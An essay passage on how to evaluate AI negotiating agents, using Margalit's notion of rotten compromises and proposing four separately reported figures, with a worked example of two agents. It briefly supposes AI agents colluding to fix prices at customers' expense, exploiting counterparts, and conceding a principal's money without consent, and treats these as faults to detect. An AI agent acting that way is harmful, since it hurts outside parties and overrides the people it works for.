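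Margalit's own statements differ on how absolute this prohibition is. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a talk on the book of that name, Margalit (2009) insisted people must avoid rotten compromises "come what may". In the earlier lectures, he calls that phrase an overstatement and allows a rotten compromise if it is the only way to prevent much worse cruelty. A reviewer in Commonweal found the thesis ambiguous for a related reason. Inhuman regimes are not all equally bad, and Margalit considers a compromise with Stalin's regime more acceptable than one with Hitler's.

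Margalit also argues that a deal is not always good enough just because it improves on having no deal. The United States Constitution allowed the import of slaves until 1808. James Madison defended this by pointing out that the old arrangement would have allowed it forever. Margalit rejects the comparison because he thinks people should not accept systematic cruelty for longer than a generation for the sake of a better future, unless the alternative is much worse. The enslaved people had no part in the negotiations. In the 2009 talk, Margalit agreed with a questioner that most rotten compromises come at the expense of a third party, as at Munich, where Czechoslovakia had no say.

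None of the three standards reveals harm to outsiders when applied only to the negotiating parties. If two AI agents agree to fix prices, their deal is peaceful and may also be efficient and equal between the two sellers, but their customers pay more. An evaluator therefore has to check separately for harm to outsiders or count them among the parties. With that addition, Margalit's position sets the limit that conflict avoidance lacked. An agent may accept an unfair deal to keep the peace, but not one that subjects people to cruelty, unless refusing would lead to worse.

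### The principal's interest

People usually employ a negotiating agent to get a good deal for themselves, which suggests a fourth standard.

1. The agent bargains with authority and money that belong to its principal.
2. The other side can bargain for itself or send an agent of its own.
3. An agent that gives away its principal's gains is therefore being generous at somebody else's expense.

On this view, the evaluator should measure only how much the principal gained over its outside option. The obvious objection is that an agent would get full marks for exploiting everyone it met, and A's agent would do best by talking B's agent into the deal at (11, 1). Concern for A's reputation would discourage this only if others might find out. A better reply is that acting for someone has limits even when nobody is watching. We expect a lawyer to press a client's claim without forging evidence, and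 we can expect an AI agent to bargain hard without lying or harming outsiders.

How much an agent may concede to the other side depends on what the principal would lose. If the other side can gain without the principal losing anything, the agent should agree, and may be able to ask for something in return. If A's agent could get the lopsided deal but chooses the full licence, it gives up 4 of A's money so that B gains 3. A might approve, because it hopes to work with B again or thinks the equal deal is right, but the agent shouldn't decide this on A's behalf.

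Refusing unfair offers raises the same issue from B's side. B's agent can make the lopsided offer unprofitable for A only by turning down deals that B would gain from. If B bargains only once, B loses those gains and the benefit goes to the companies A meets next. The agent should follow such a policy only if B knows about the loss and accepts it. Whatever its views on cooperation, the agent should never sign a deal that is worse for B than B's outside option unless B has agreed to that sacrifice.

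It isn't always clear who the principal is. Anthropic's summary of its constitution for the Claude models lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the models, and the end users. If an online shop uses such a model to agree prices with its customers, the shop is the operator and the customer is the user, so the model has a principal on each side of the sale. A lower price helps the customer at the shop's expense. An evaluator who scores "the principal's gain" would first have to decide whose gain to count.

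### Three uses of an evaluation

A company choosing an agent to bargain for it should put its own interest first. It has no particular reason to prefer an agent that increases the joint surplus if the other side gets all of the gain. It does need to know when an agent accepts deals worse than the company's outside option, because an agent with good average results can still sign a few ruinous contracts.

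An evaluation should also look at how the agent gets its results. Cosentino and colleagues point out that outcome scores don't show whether an agent is using what it knows about the other side strategically or merely being accommodating. Suppose two seller agents work out that a buyer wants fast delivery. One offers it free, and the other offers it for a higher price. A generous buyer might pay both the same, but the first agent would do badly against a tougher buyer. Cosentino and colleagues therefore measure, turn by turn, how far an agent moves towards what it thinks the other side wants and what happens to the terms it values most.

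The operator of an online marketplace has thousands of principals on both sides of its deals, so it can't take any one principal's interest as its guide. Joint surplus should come first, provided that nobody ends up below their outside option. Suppose each deal could produce a gain of 20. One population of agents captures 90 per cent of the gain but always splits what it captures 90/10, and another captures 70 per cent and splits it equally. If every principal is as likely to get the large share as the small one, they average 9 per deal with the first population and 7 with the second, so over many deals everyone can expect to be better off with the first.

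The split of a single deal matters less in a market than it does to a person making only one large purchase. But if the buyers always win, the sellers average 1.8 instead of 7, so the market's operator needs to break down the split by role and by the agent each principal uses. A persistent loser has a good complaint even if the total is high, unless somebody actually compensates it.

When a breakdown in bargaining could be catastrophic, avoiding destructive conflict should come first. A small difference in the risk of a fight can outweigh any difference between the peaceful deals, and most of the losses may fall on people who chose neither agent. Coe argued that war can be the more efficient choice when peace costs more than fighting, but that condition is hard to meet if a fight could ruin everyone. Fairness still matters, mainly because agents that share a rule for dividing the gains, or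 accept more than one, have less to fight about. However, an agent that prefers ruin to a slightly unfair share is dangerous even if its rule is a good one.

Commercial negotiations can't provide evidence for this use, because the agents need to be able to threaten and harm each other in the test. Some counterparts should make unreasonable demands. Because fights between capable agents may be rare, the evaluator should also record threats and commitments that would have led to a fight if the other side had not yielded. Otherwise, an agent that avoids fights only because its opponents back down will look safe.

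### Four figures instead of one

Evaluators often don't know how others will use their results. They could publish four figures in a fixed order, without combining them.

1. **Breaches of outside options:** how many deals left a party worse off than walking away, and by how much.
2. **Destructive conflicts:** how often the parties fought, and what it cost them.
3. **Joint surplus:** how much of the possible gain the parties achieved.
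4. **Split:** how they divided it.

The figure for breaches and fights comes first because a high total can conceal them. This order follows an idea similar to Margalit's outlook, which a reviewer in The New York Review of Books described as "negative politics" because it deals with evils before it pursues ideals. Parts of this approach are already in use. In *TERMS-Bench*, a deal that loses money lowers the agent's average and also counts as a critical violation. Combining the two in a single score would penalise the agent twice, but reporting them separately gives more information.

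The first figure also helps with coercion if the evaluator measures outside options before any threat. Margalit counts a threat as coercive if it makes all of its target's options noticeably worse than before. If A's threat to sue makes B sign a deal worth 1, the deal is a breach when measured against B's original outside option of 2. Nobody fought and the deal may be efficient, so the first figure may be the only one of the four that clearly shows a problem.

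In an invented example, an evaluator tests two agents, X and Y, in the same 100 negotiations. In 80 of them, a deal could create a joint surplus of up to 10. In the other 20, no deal would benefit both sides. Either side can also start a lawsuit, which costs each of them 10. X signs a deal every time. In each of the 80 negotiations with a possible surplus, X's principal gains 3 and the other side gains 6. In each of the other 20, its principal loses 3 and the other side gains 2. Y walks away from all 20 of those. In the remaining 80, it signs 74 deals worth 4.5 to each side, walks away five times and ends up in one lawsuit.

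| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 74% |
| Breaches of outside options | 20 | 0 |
| Destructive conflicts | 0 | 1 |
| Share of possible joint surplus | 88% | 81% |
| Total gain of the agent's principal | 180 | 323 |
| Total gain of the other side | 520 | 323 |

If the evaluator averages the agreement rate and the share of the joint surplus, X scores 94 and Y scores 77. But X ranks second on the ordered figures, because it signed 20 deals that its principal should have refused. A company choosing an agent should also prefer Y, since Y would earn it almost twice as much.

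A marketplace might still prefer X because its total is higher. A simple program that blocked any contract below the principal's limit would prevent the 20 breaches and raise the share of the joint surplus that X achieves to 90 per cent. But X's principals would still get only a third of the gains, so the marketplace would have to ask whether the same people always used X. An evaluator can see the need to block these contracts from the separate figures but not from a score of 94.

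Following the order mechanically would be a mistake in a dispute where a lawsuit stood for a catastrophe. Y would still rank first because it has no breaches, even though it fought and X did not. In such a dispute, destructive conflict has to come before breaches. X's record of no fights is also weak evidence that it is safe, because an agent that fought in 3 per cent of disputes would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 without a fight.

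A strict order also lets any breach outweigh any amount of joint surplus, so an agent that once overpaid by a few pence would rank below one that never committed a breach but wasted half the value of every deal. The evaluator should therefore report the size of each breach as well as the number of breaches, and set in advance how large a loss must be to count against an agent. A fixed order is useful for presenting results, and it stops an evaluator from leading with whichever figure makes a favoured agent look best. The choice of agent, however, should depend on its intended use.

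Some people will still need a single number, because developers usually train agents on one reward and a buyer comparing ten agents will want a ranking. They can combine the figures themselves, with weights that suit their purpose. A company might count only its own gain and exclude any agent that breaches its limit, and a marketplace might add both sides' gains and subtract a penalty when the same parties keep losing. Each can change its weights later, but only if the evaluator has published the separate figures.
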